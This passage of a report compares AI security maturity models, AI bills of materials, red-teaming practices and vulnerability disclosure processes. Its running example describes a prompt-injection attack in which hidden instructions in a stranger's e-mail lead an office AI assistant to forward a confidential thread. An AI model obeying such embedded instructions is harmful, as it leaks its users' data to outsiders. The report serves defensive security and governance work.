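The objection also applies to security ladders, most clearly to SANS's caps. A twelve-person start-up that tests its AI product hard and documents the results, but has no AI policy or committee, might score 4 for Protect, 3 for Utilize and 1 for Govern. Its average is 2.65, but the caps put it at Stage 2. SANS argues that without governance, the people protecting AI systems have no policy to give them authority. The founder could answer that everyone sits in one room and does what the founder says. That is a good answer for twelve people and two AI tools, but it gets weaker as the company adds staff and agents that the founder has never heard of. The cap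 is at least a warning that this will happen.

The Cloud Security Alliance is more flexible. A company may replace one control objective with another, as long as the substitute represents the same level. Some high-level objectives in one category depend on progress in another, but the Alliance treats these dependencies as guidance rather than strict requirements. For example, a company that automated its inventory from the beginning need not reconcile three sources by hand to qualify for Level 2.

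Substitution lets a company show in different ways that it has reached a level, but it doesn't change the order of the levels. It also makes grades harder to compare, because two companies at Level 3 may have met different objectives and chosen different substitutes. An assessor can use the written reason for each objective to check whether a substitute supports the same conclusion. The start-up might offer a signed page naming who may connect an agent to e-mail and who can disconnect it. If the original objective was meant to show that somebody has that authority, the page may be as good as a committee's charter.

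## Which level an organisation should aim for

The highest level is rarely a sensible target. The Cloud Security Alliance advises most organisations not to aim for Level 5 even in most of its twelve categories. The step up from Level 4 is often steep, and for many uses of AI it reduces risk too little to justify the cost.

Some top scores also have little to do with a company's own flaws. In the SANS Institute's self-assessment, a company earns a 5 for governance structure when outsiders recognise its governance and it influences industry standards. It earns a 5 for training when its expertise attracts people from elsewhere and it mentors other organisations. None of this would stop the office assistant from forwarding a confidential thread. Moving from 2 to 3 on agent identity probably would help, because at level 3 every agent has its own credentials, limited access and a documented owner.

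A company can base a more modest target on what sort of organisation it is, the AI it deploys, or the attackers it wants to withstand. The same company can arrive at quite different targets depending on which of these it uses.

### Fitting the level to the organisation

The Alliance and SANS both start from a description of the organisation. Their main recommendations, in rough order of ambition, are:

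| Organisation | Target | Whose advice |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI very little, or only as basic features of bought-in software | Stage 2 | SANS |
| Smaller, or new to AI | Level 2 to 3, as a starting point | Alliance |
| Processes regulated data or offers AI to customers | Stage 3 or above, in most cases | SANS |
| Many enterprises | Level 3 to 4 in the foundational and structural categories, and 4 to 5 in a few that matter most to them | Alliance |
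| Wants AI security to be a competitive advantage | Stage 5 | SANS |

The levels in the two models aren't equivalent, so a company has to choose a model before it sets a target level. In the SANS model, the lowest pillar score caps the overall stage, so a company aiming for Stage 5 needs at least a 4 in all three pillars, including the use of AI in its own security work.

In its advice for enterprises, the Alliance gives no general target for its Procedural Domain, which includes the assessment of AI providers and incident response, and notes that these processes usually mature later than the rest. This gap matters for managing vulnerabilities because a company that buys its AI depends heavily on how well it assesses its providers. Such a company could reasonably make provider assessment one of the few categories where it aims higher. The Alliance recommends setting a target and a date for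 each category, such as Level 4 in security monitoring within twelve months, which makes such choices visible.

Size is only a rough guide to the right target. Cochran tells organisations that use a lot of AI, but whose staff know little about it, to raise governance to Stage 3 immediately, whatever technical threats they face. A small firm where everyone has an AI agent could fall into this group, while a large manufacturer with two AI pilot projects might not.

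In its announcement of the model, SANS Institute (2026) says that a 30-person company with evidence for Stage 2 is more secure than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 without documents. This goes too far, because the enterprise may test its systems well and write little down. The comparison works better as a guide to which grade a customer can rely on, since the customer can check the small company's evidence.

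The larger difficulty is that these targets describe a whole organisation, while an attacker needs only one system. Suppose the company with the office assistant considers it a basic feature of its office software and therefore aims for Stage 2. On the SANS question about agents, a company scores 2 when some of its agents have their own credentials but it doesn't limit their access consistently. The company could meet its target with an assistant that reads mail from strangers and can write to anyone. The supplier might have added the ability to send mail in an update after the company set the target.

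### Fitting the level to what is deployed

OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model sets the target separately for each agent or workflow. OWASP published it on 3 June 2026 in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, and it is separate from AIMA, the OWASP assessment with yes-or-no questions. The model is a grid. One side lists kinds of deployment, which Infosecurity Magazine gives as follows:

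| Tier | Kind of deployment | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI | Staff use AI tools without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1 | Vendor embedded assistant | The supplier controls everything, and the organisation only uses it |
| AT2 | Platform integrated | An AI platform works with the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | Citizen developer agent | Staff without programming skills configure an agent that acts on real data |
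| AT4 | Code executing agent | The agent writes code and runs it with local or cloud privileges |
| AT5 | Custom in-house agent | The organisation builds the agent and controls its identity, tools and limits |

The other side of the grid has levels of governance:

| Level | Governance |
|---|---|
| 0 | No policies for agents, minimal logging, and the same incident handling as for any other IT |
| 1 | General AI policies and occasional red teaming, but no defined limits on what an agent may do by itself |
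| 2 | Formal policies, a named owner, logs and an AI bill of materials; a person must be involved in high-impact decisions, and monitoring is periodic |
| 3 | Real-time monitoring, switches that stop an agent, and policies that software can enforce |
| 4 | Controls that the organisation keeps adjusting as agents, threats and regulations change |

Press accounts of the grid differ on its size. Infosecurity Magazine lists governance levels only up to 3, while VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* includes Level 4. Five levels seems more likely, because Infosecurity Magazine also describes the scale as running up to adaptive, automated enforcement. Its list of deployments also stops early, at custom agents, but it describes the range as continuing to multi-agent and federated systems, which presumably have their own tiers.

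Each cell has a colour. Green means that governance matches the deployment. Yellow means that the security and governance teams may not see everything the agent does, and red means that the organisation is running the agent without the governance it needs. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security who co-led the report, told an audience in London not to operate in the red cells.

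The office assistant is at about AT2, since the company bought it and connected it to its own mail. The same assistant would be at AT3 if an employee had built it on a no-code platform, and at AT0 if the employee had told nobody. If the company has a general AI policy and once had a red team look at the assistant, but has never decided what the assistant may do without asking, its governance is at Level 1. The assistant can send a confidential thread to any address, with no limits on when it may do so, so it is hard to place in a green cell.

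If an organisation's controls are too weak for an AI agent, OWASP suggests either adding controls designed for agents or reducing the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough.

If the company chooses more governance, it could start with Level 2, which means naming an owner for the assistant, keeping logs, and requiring an employee to approve high-impact actions. If mail to a new outside address counts as high-impact, the employee can stop the stranger's attack by reading the approval request and rejecting it. A leak that gets through may go unnoticed until the next periodic review. Fogel argues that agents work so fast that monitoring must keep pace with them, which suggests Level 3. Level 3 is a large project for one mail assistant and makes more sense if the company plans to run many agents.

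Alternatively, the company could let the assistant write drafts but not send mail. An administrator might be able to make this change in an afternoon. The flaw would remain, because the hidden passage would still reach the model and could still distort the summary the employee reads, but the assistant could no longer send the thread out by itself.

This change wouldn't move the assistant to another tier. The tiers mostly describe who built an agent and what kind of platform it runs on, so an assistant that only reads mail and one that also sends it can both be at AT2. According to VPN Central, OWASP treats autonomy as varying within every category of agent. A company that cuts permissions should record what it removed and why it now considers its governance sufficient, because the agent's position on the grid won't show either.

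Several groups of experts favour tighter permissions for AI agents. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth to third in its 2026 list of risks for language models. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises guidance that security agencies of the Five Eyes countries issued in May. The agencies recommend starting agents on low-risk tasks without sensitive data and giving them the least access they need, and they expect surprises until evaluation methods improve. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society rank permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the field's priorities. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a start-up that sells tools for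 overseeing agents.

This is expert agreement, not a measurement of how many attacks tighter permissions prevent. The reasoning is still good for the office assistant, because removing a permission works regardless of what the model does.

Staff may go around the restriction. If the approved assistant can't send email, somebody may connect a private one that can, and the company then has an agent at AT0 that no policy covers. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP project, said at the same event that people hiding their use of AI is itself a vulnerability. He advises organisations to find the most advanced agents in use, start with the riskiest work, and then decide whether to invest in controls or constrain the agent.

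### Fitting the level to the attacker

A level can also describe whom an organisation could keep out. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, a US research institute. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The report sets out five security levels, each of which corresponds to a kind of attacker that the defences should probably stop:

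| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state organisations, when the target is a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes how the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker. They then proposed a set of defences that should roughly achieve each level. In this scheme, practices matter as a means of stopping a particular attacker.

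RAND researchers have since applied the approach to what developers know about building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 ways to steal techniques and design knowledge, and five levels of protection against the same five kinds of attacker. Some insights can be passed on in a short conversation, so the defences have to cover people as well as computers. The lower two levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The upper two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work and travel, and some measures might take years of preparation and government help.

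Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which insights deserve which level. A developer could protect its most valuable technique against states and the rest against criminals. With this approach, a developer can see more clearly than in the practice-based models what it would have to give up to stop a state. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level, SL5, which suggests that an ordinary security budget would fall far short. A first version of a standard for SL5 concentrates on requirements that developers must plan for years ahead, such as those for buildings and hardware.

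A level based on attackers can fall even if the organisation changes nothing, because attackers can become more capable. Levels based on practices are more stable, so a company that keeps enforcing its deadlines keeps its grade in defect management. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If a criminal group can now do what only a state could do in 2024, a developer that has changed nothing may no longer be at SL3. Attacker-based levels are therefore inconvenient for anyone who wants a stable grade, but they are closer to what a security team needs to know.

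Levels defined by the attackers an organisation can stop are also harder to check than levels defined by practices. An assessor can inspect a log of quarterly tests, but can't observe in advance whether an intelligence service will fail to break in. The level rests on experts' estimates of what attackers can do, and an assessor who checks for the recommended defences instead is assessing practices again. Attacking the system with the skill and resources of the intended attacker would be a more direct test. Gekker and colleagues list specifications for such red teaming as the second most cost-effective priority, so the field evidently doesn't consider the existing ones good enough.

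RAND's levels cover theft, which is only part of the subject here. A developer could protect its weights from every government and still release a model that follows instructions hidden in an e-mail. RAND's underlying question of which attackers to stop is still useful to a deployer. The stranger who attacked the office assistant needed only an e-mail account and a paragraph of text, so an amateur could carry out the attack. A company could reach Level 3 across its security programme and still be unable to stop it. If the company starts from the attacker, its first target is to defend against anyone who can send its staff a message, before it turns to criminal syndicates.

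### Who is graded

All of these targets assume that the organisation with the target can do the work. With AI, the work is usually split between a deployer, a developer and sometimes a cloud provider or software supplier in between. The split depends on which of the Cloud Security Alliance's kinds of deployment a company uses. The table shows who can usually change each part of the system when somebody finds a flaw in it:

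| Part to change | Self-hosted model | Model on a cloud platform | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and software that run the model | Deployer | Cloud provider | Supplier |
| Choice of model version | Deployer | Deployer, from those on offer | Supplier |
| What the model has learned | Developer, or the deployer through further training | Mainly the developer | Developer |
| Instructions, filters and tools around the model | Deployer | Deployer, sometimes with the provider's filters | Supplier, apart from a few settings |
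| Mailboxes and files the system can reach | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, within the product's settings |

The Alliance groups finished products with direct access to a developer's model over an API, which lets a company's own programs call the model. The two are rather different when it comes to fixing flaws. A company that uses an API writes its own instructions and chooses its own tools, while the developer runs the machines, so the company's position is closer to the cloud column.

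A deployer that hosts its own model has the most control and the most work. It can replace, retrain or switch off the model without asking anybody, but it doesn't benefit from a more robust version until it installs it. A customer of a finished product gets such updates automatically, along with any new weaknesses they introduce.

In every column, the deployer has some control over what the system can access. Advice to deployers therefore often includes limiting permissions, which may be their only quick response to a flaw in a model they didn't train.

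A deployer can manage its own share of the work well and still depend on a supplier it can't inspect. On the SANS Institute question about suppliers, a company scores 3 if it documents its vendor assessments and has a process for verifying models and services. The company with the office assistant could score 3 by sending its supplier a questionnaire, reviewing the answers and filing them. This can expose a careless supplier, but it doesn't establish how the model behaves when an e-mail contains a hidden instruction. To score 4, the company must scan models automatically before it buys or deploys them, but a customer of a finished product normally has no model file to scan.

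In the Alliance's AI Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire, a supplier attests to the controls it has in place. Because suppliers are given the same questions, a customer can compare them and see which questions each one declines to answer. The answers are still the supplier's own statements, so a customer should ask for evidence behind the most important ones. For the office assistant, this evidence might be the results of tests with hidden instructions and the time the supplier took to respond to the last reported flaw.

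Asking for a supplier's maturity level is of limited use because the Alliance grades the supplier's security programme, not its product. A supplier could be at Level 4 because it controls its employees' coding assistants and keeps excellent records, while the product it sells has a serious flaw. Level 3 may also mean very different things for two deployers if one runs its own models and the other buys everything in. The second leaves out the objectives that apply only to self-hosting, and more of its security depends on work that its grade doesn't cover.

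Better outside checks on developers would help. The leaders in Gekker and colleagues' paper rank protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendation. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias from this conflict of interest.

Two non-profits assess the leading AI developers. SaferAI rates how they manage risk, and a panel of experts gives them letter grades for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Both assessments cover much more than security, including the risk of catastrophic misuse, and vulnerability handling is a small part of each. Both also rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. One of the more than thirty indicators in the summer 2025 edition of the index was whether a company paid outsiders to report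 flaws in its models. A deployer choosing between two developers could learn from this indicator which of them invites such reports, but not how quickly either acts on them.

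## Finding vulnerabilities through inventories and adversarial testing

Outside researchers report some of the flaws in an organisation's AI systems, and the organisation has to find the rest itself. At a low level of maturity, it tests whichever systems come to its attention, usually once, and files the results. At a high level, it knows which systems it has, tests them again when something changes, and tracks each finding until someone has dealt with it.

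### What an AI bill of materials lists

The search starts with an inventory, because nobody tests a system they have never heard of. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries work together, published guidelines on what an AI bill of materials should contain. They list 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Examples of what it records |
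|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the list, when, and with which tool |
| System | Components, version, and the flow of data between components and to outside services |
| Models | Producer, version, known limitations, how the producer trained the model, and a hash (a short code that changes if the file does) |
| Datasets | Origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
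| Security | Controls, certifications, and links to databases of known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | Robustness against manipulation, uptime, and time taken to resolve incidents |

When someone reports a flaw in a particular version of a model, a company that keeps an inventory of the models in its systems can look up which systems contain that version instead of having to ask every team.

The Working Group considered including an AI system's level of autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It left this out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. A complete bill of materials for the office assistant would therefore show that it exchanges data with staff mailboxes, but might not show that it can send mail without human approval. The Working Group also acknowledges that the list is not enough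 by itself and that organisations need to connect it to scanning tools and security advisories.

AI bills of materials have no agreed minimum content. The G7 calls its elements "minimum" but also "not mandatory", and Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that such a list can't serve as a minimum. They also consider some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently, and would start with a smaller set of fields that companies can produce now. Ordinary software already has a set of minimum elements, which also applies to AI software according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026). But this set covers the code around a model better than the model's training data. If a maturity model requires only that a company have AI bills of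 materials, two companies can both meet the requirement with very different documents.

Many of these bills of materials would be rather empty. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate one from the public page of each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The tool gave them an average completeness score of 54 out of 100. Every document had all the required fields, but these fields, such as a serial number and a format version, identify the document and reveal little about the model. Documentation of the model itself, such as its training data, evaluation and limitations, was about 20% complete on average. Only 39% of the documents named any dataset, and 211 of the 97,940 had a meaningful description.

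The score measures how many fields are filled in, not whether their contents are true. It also reflects what publishers put on a public page, and a company that builds its own models can fill in more. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* describes a 2024 trial at a large software company, where the standard's fields covered everything on the developers' internal checklists. A deployer that downloads a model usually has only the public page, so it would have to ask the publisher about many of the blanks in its inventory.

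### Systems missing from the list

A bill of materials describes a system that somebody has decided to document, so a company's bills of materials can be complete in every field even if its staff use dozens of AI tools it doesn't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the examples of a business approving agent pilots before the security team sees the purchase request, and a marketing employee setting up an AI agent platform over a weekend. Its maturity model puts the register of approved deployments under governance and the technical search for AI systems under organisation management. A company needs both because it finds unapproved systems by comparing what it approved with what is running.

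An incomplete inventory distorts any figure for coverage, the share of AI systems that a company has tested. Suppose a company lists 50 AI systems, has tested 40 of them, and reports 80% coverage. If its staff use another 30 systems that nobody has listed or tested, its real coverage is 50% (40 of 80). An assessor could check all 40 test reports, find nothing wrong with them, and still not notice the unlisted systems.

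The company can estimate how many systems it has missed by searching in a second way. Suppose it searches its network logs and finds 40 AI systems, 25 of which are on its list of 50. The logs therefore include half of the listed systems. If they also include half of all the company's AI systems, the total is 80. The company now knows of 65 (50 on the list and 15 new ones), so it can expect about 15 more that appear in neither source. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way.

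The estimate works only if the two sources are independent. If the company compiled its list partly from the same logs, the overlap will be larger and the estimated total too low. Tools that employees use on their own phones may not appear in either source. Still, a rough estimate is better than assuming the list is complete.

Finding unlisted AI systems lowers a company's reported test coverage. If a company has tested 40 of its 50 listed systems and then finds 30 more, its coverage drops from 80% to 50%, although the only change is that it can now test them. Rewarding high coverage therefore gives staff a reason not to look. It is safer to report the numbers separately and describe how the company searched. If it had found only 15 of the missing systems in March, for example, it would report "40 tested, 50 listed, 15 more found in March".

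### Red teaming as a graded practice

Once a company knows what it has, it can attack it. Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it with permission, and it can be anything from an afternoon with a chatbot to a programme that never stops. The grades below combine ideas from the maturity models and from the research on red teaming:

| Practice | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-off exercise | Evidence that particular attacks work | Goes out of date when the system changes |
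| Test before each release | A chance to fix flaws before users meet them | Misses changes after release, including a supplier's |
| Repeated automated testing | Detection of flaws that return or arrive with an update | Mostly repeats attacks that somebody has already thought of |
| Independent testing with a duty to fix | Testers with no stake in a good result, and action on what they find | Expensive, so usually infrequent |

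Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) argue in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that red teaming has to be cyclical, especially when an application's structure changes. Manual testing is too slow and expensive to repeat often, and human testers can be inconsistent. Automation solves much of this, but people remain indispensable, according to a lesson the review cites from the red teaming of 100 generative AI products.

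Tests also need to be repeated because a model may respond differently to the same input. If the office assistant follows a hidden instruction one time in ten, it will pass a single test 90% of the time. According to earlier research cited in *AVISE* (2026), most frameworks for testing the security of language models treat each run as an isolated event. A company that runs such a tool every night tests often, but may not have anyone comparing results across runs.

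The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for its AI Controls Matrix recommend yearly independent assessments by qualified people outside the teams that build or run the system. The assessors should agree on objectives and scope beforehand and include adversarial testing where it applies. These assessments can't replace automated tests, because a lot can change in a year. But the people who write the automated tests probably share some assumptions with the people who built the system, and an outsider is more likely to question those assumptions.

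The duty to fix matters most for vulnerability management. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that organisations should track the issues that red teams find, rank them by risk, mitigate them, and check that the fixes cause no new problems. Otherwise, they say, red teaming is just for show. They don't expect an organisation to address every risk, so a reasonable duty would be to fix each finding or have a named person accept the risk in writing.

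### Testing the model and testing the system

Majumdar and colleagues think that most AI red teaming focuses too narrowly on models, and they propose doing it at two levels. Micro-level red teaming tests the model to find the limits of what it can do, unusual cases in which it behaves unexpectedly, and risks that it would bring to any product. Macro-level red teaming examines the whole system and the organisation around it in seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

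For the office assistant, a micro-level test would measure how often the model follows instructions that it should treat as content. The developer can run this test without knowing anything about the company. In a macro-level exercise, the red team would start at inception by asking whether the assistant needs to send mail at all. At the design stage, it would look at what the assistant can access and whether an employee has to approve its actions. During maintenance, it would check whether anyone notices when the assistant starts to behave differently. At retirement, it would check whether the old assistant's access and stored data have been removed.

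Good test results for the model don't guarantee good results for the system, or vice versa. A model that rarely follows hidden instructions can still do serious damage if it reads thousands of messages a day and can write to anyone. A model that follows them more often may be acceptable in an assistant that can only show a summary to the employee who asked for it. Majumdar and colleagues therefore want the company to reassess the system when a new weakness is found in the model, and testers to base their choice of model tests partly on how staff use the system.

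A deployer gets more from testing the system than from testing the model, because it can change the system. It can ask the developer for test results on the model. A maturity grade for "red teaming" should indicate whether the company has tested the system, the model or both. The two-level scheme is a proposal, and Majumdar and colleagues offer no measurements showing that organisations using it find more flaws.

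### How much to borrow from cybersecurity

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a branch of the older practice in which security teams attack their own computer networks. Its main reason is that attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whether it is in the model or the software, so a team that tests only the model or only the software is not imitating a real attacker.

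Sinha and colleagues also think AI red teams lack discipline. A cyber red team normally starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what resources and for what purpose. It also agrees on rules of engagement with the host organisation, covering scope, limits and legal protection. Afterwards, the team has to demonstrate and explain its findings, and the host has to work with it on mitigations. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stage in which the parties agree on such things, and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, though, because a company's red team may agree on detailed rules without publishing them.

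Those who disagree think AI systems are fundamentally different from other systems. They want separate bug bounties and disclosure centres for AI, and worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

However, they don't want AI red teams simply to copy the old routine, because several things would be lost:

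- Some failures appear only in rare situations and don't come from one identifiable mistake, so testers need to vary conditions and repeat their tests.
- Many weaknesses have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend reporting each as a class of vulnerability, with particular examples listed under it, and designing systems that don't depend on a perfectly secure model.
- AI can harm users and society in ways that a security team isn't trained to recognise. Testing for effects on mental health, for instance, calls for psychologists.

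Majumdar and colleagues complain that cybersecurity has already reduced red teaming to an adversarial exercise, when its older purpose was to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone built anything.

For vulnerabilities in the sense used here, Sinha and colleagues make the stronger argument. The attack in which a stranger e-mails the office assistant works only if the model is weak, the assistant is connected to e-mail and an approval step is missing. A team with a threat model would consider all three together. The broader harms also matter, but many involve no attacker.

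### Exercises that give false assurance

A company can complete every formal step of a cyber red-teaming exercise and still learn little. Gekker and colleagues give three reasons: organisations often provide too few people and too little money, restrict what the testers may do, or have no way to make anyone fix the findings. The exercise then ends with a reassuring report, although a real attacker would have had more time and fewer restrictions.

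Gekker and colleagues judge that companies can generally buy red teaming that imitates criminals and some of the stronger institutional attackers, but that no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states. An AI developer whose models might interest a foreign state therefore gets little evidence from passing a commercial test that it could withstand those attackers.

They propose a written specification for each class of attacker, stating the expertise and size of the team, the length and budget of the exercise, and the access the testers start with. For the most capable attackers, the testers would get an insider's access and detailed knowledge of the system, to make up for the intelligence a state could gather over years. The specification would also set deadlines for fixes, for example two weeks for urgent vulnerabilities and four for high-priority ones, and require a retest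 afterwards. It would cover weaknesses the testers noticed but didn't exploit in time, which an organisation might otherwise dismiss.

No such standard exists yet, and it would be difficult to write. If the requirements are vague, a company can claim to meet them with a token exercise, and if they are too rigid, companies may refuse to adopt them. Few people have the necessary skills. Irregular's conflict of interest applies here too, because it also sells red teaming. The proposal is mainly meant to prevent model theft and sabotage of developers' work, so it would be excessive for one mail assistant, but the three common failings can affect an exercise of any size. If a company gives its tester two days and no access to the mail connection, a clean result is almost no evidence that the assistant is free of the most important flaw.

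### What a count of findings means

Red teams often summarise their work by counting the flaws they found. This count depends on both how many flaws exist and what share of them the testers catch, so a company can't tell from the count alone whether its systems have more flaws than before. Suppose testers find 5 of the 20 flaws in a company's systems one year and 12 flaws the next. The systems may now have 48 flaws, of which the testers again found a quarter, or only 16, of which better testers found three quarters.

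Setting a target for the number of findings makes this worse, whether the target is low or high. If managers want a low number, the easiest way to get it is to test less. If they pay for a high number, testers may collect easy flaws, which is one reason Majumdar and colleagues warn against treating red teaming as a hunt for "gotcha" flags. Testers can also count the same weakness once or many times, depending on whether they record the cause or every input that triggers it.

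The usual measure in adversarial testing is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs that make a system misbehave. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the rate describes one particular session and may not be reproducible, though averaging many sessions helps. It also depends on whether the inputs suit the application, so a banking chatbot's rate on general questions may mean little. Like coverage, the rate depends on what someone chose to include in the total. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises comparisons of these rates, focusing on jailbreaks but extending the criticism to many other kinds of AI red teaming. It also quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can help lead to quantitative tests.

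A count becomes more useful when the company reports it with the scope of the test, the effort, the access the testers had, and the share of findings that somebody has fixed. For the company above, the two years might look like this:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 5 | 12 |
| Scope | The model's answers | The assistant, its mail connection and its monitoring |
| Effort | 4 tester-days | 20 tester-days |
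| Access | An ordinary user's account | Settings, instructions and logs as well |
| Fixed and retested | 1 of 5 (20%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The higher number of findings doesn't necessarily mean that the systems got worse, because the testers examined more, for longer and with better access. The fall in findings per tester-day from 1.25 to 0.6 doesn't prove that the systems have improved either, since this rate often falls because testers find the easiest flaws first.

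The clearest improvement is in the share of flaws fixed, although a company can inflate this too by fixing nine trivial flaws and leaving three serious ones open. It should list open findings by severity and count a flaw as fixed only after a retest. It should list flaws it has mitigated but can't remove separately, so that whoever next extends the office assistant's permissions knows about them.

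## Receiving vulnerability reports from outsiders

Outsiders can find flaws in an AI system that the organisation's own testing missed. They may be professional security researchers or customers who noticed something odd, and they usually have no duty to report what they find. Many organisations therefore publish a disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders can report vulnerabilities and what they can expect in return. A programme that pays for reports is called a bug bounty.

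Most of the scales for grading how organisations receive outside vulnerability reports are older than the AI security maturity models and cover the subject in more detail. When the flaw is in an AI system, the main weakness of these older scales is that the organisation decides which reports count.

### How a report travels

Suppose a researcher discovers that the office assistant follows instructions hidden in e-mails, and reports this to the assistant's supplier. FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Maturity Document* (2019), a guide for teams that deal with flaws in their company's products, describes the steps that follow:

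1. Receipt: the report arrives through a published e-mail address or web form.
2. Qualification: somebody checks the report and decides whether to accept it as a vulnerability. The researcher may have made a mistake or misunderstood a feature.
3. Analysis: an expert works out how the flaw operates, which versions have it and what an attacker could do with it.
4. Remediation: the company fixes the flaw, limits the risk or decides to do neither.
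5. Disclosure: the company tells its customers about the flaw and how to protect themselves, and credits the researcher.

CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 24 to 48 hours as a common time for acknowledging a report and 45 to 90 days for publishing the flaw. CERT/CC, which coordinates between researchers and vendors, treats these times as a starting point for negotiation. A deadline gives the vendor time to act but prevents it from delaying indefinitely.

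AI makes even the first step, sending a report, more difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws or incidents and drew on consultations with 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know which reporting channels existed, and developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. The office assistant's flaw lies partly in the model and partly in its connection to the mailboxes, so the researcher may have to contact both the developer and the supplier. Each will have its own form, and the forms compared had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and from where, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

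Reports about AI systems are also harder to qualify. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that everyone expects models to make some mistakes, so a single bad output proves little. A spam filter's vendor, for example, learns little from a report of one missed message but would want to know about an easy way to get any message past the filter. Users of a hosted model often can't see which version they are using, and it may be impossible to reproduce the problem after an update.

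### Four scales for handling reports

HackerOne, which sells bug bounty services, launched the Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model in 2015. Katie Moussouris was then its chief policy officer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *HackerOne Releases Best Practices for Vulns Disclosures*. Moussouris now runs Luta Security, a consultancy that uses the model and advises organisations on handling vulnerabilities. The model has five areas and three levels, which Moussouris (2021), in *Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, illustrates roughly like this:

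| Area | Basic | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Executives support responding to reports | A policy and process in line with international standards | A budget and dedicated staff |
| Engineering | A way to receive reports and a database to track them | Separate tracking of security bugs, with a record of decisions, deferrals and trade-offs | Use of trends and root causes to eliminate whole classes of vulnerability |
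| Communications | A verifiable channel for warning those affected | Tailored messages for researchers, partners, customers and the press | Advance notice to partners and coordinated release of fixes |
| Analytics | Counts of vulnerabilities by severity over time | Root causes fed back into development | Live tracking of attacks, with plans that change in response |
| Incentives | Thanks or small gifts, and a promise of no legal action | Money, or rewards that only this organisation can offer | Rewards designed to disrupt the market for vulnerabilities |

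Moussouris thinks companies should learn to handle vulnerabilities before they invite the public to report them. A bounty brings in reports, but the company still needs people to sort them and engineers to fix the flaws. Microsoft's security address, for example, was receiving 150,000 to 200,000 messages a year, not counting spam. Moussouris's company, Luta, sells help to companies that want to prepare for reports, but her advice is sensible anyway.

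FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, provides its document for free and offers training videos. At the document's Basic level, a team has executive backing, a published contact address and some dedicated staff, but may have few written procedures. An Intermediate team can reproduce flaws in an isolated system, keeps a list of the components in each product and finds some vulnerabilities itself. An Advanced team looks for variants of each reported flaw and lets researchers with a good record skip the first checks. If several vendors have the same flaw, the Advanced team agrees a publication date with them.

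FIRST's levels don't cover how many vulnerabilities a team can handle at once. This omission has become more important as AI makes reports easier to write. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty in October, after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google's team would presumably do well on FIRST's criteria, but it still had to close one of its channels. The reports were about ordinary software, but a similar surge could cause a team to miss a good report about an AI system.

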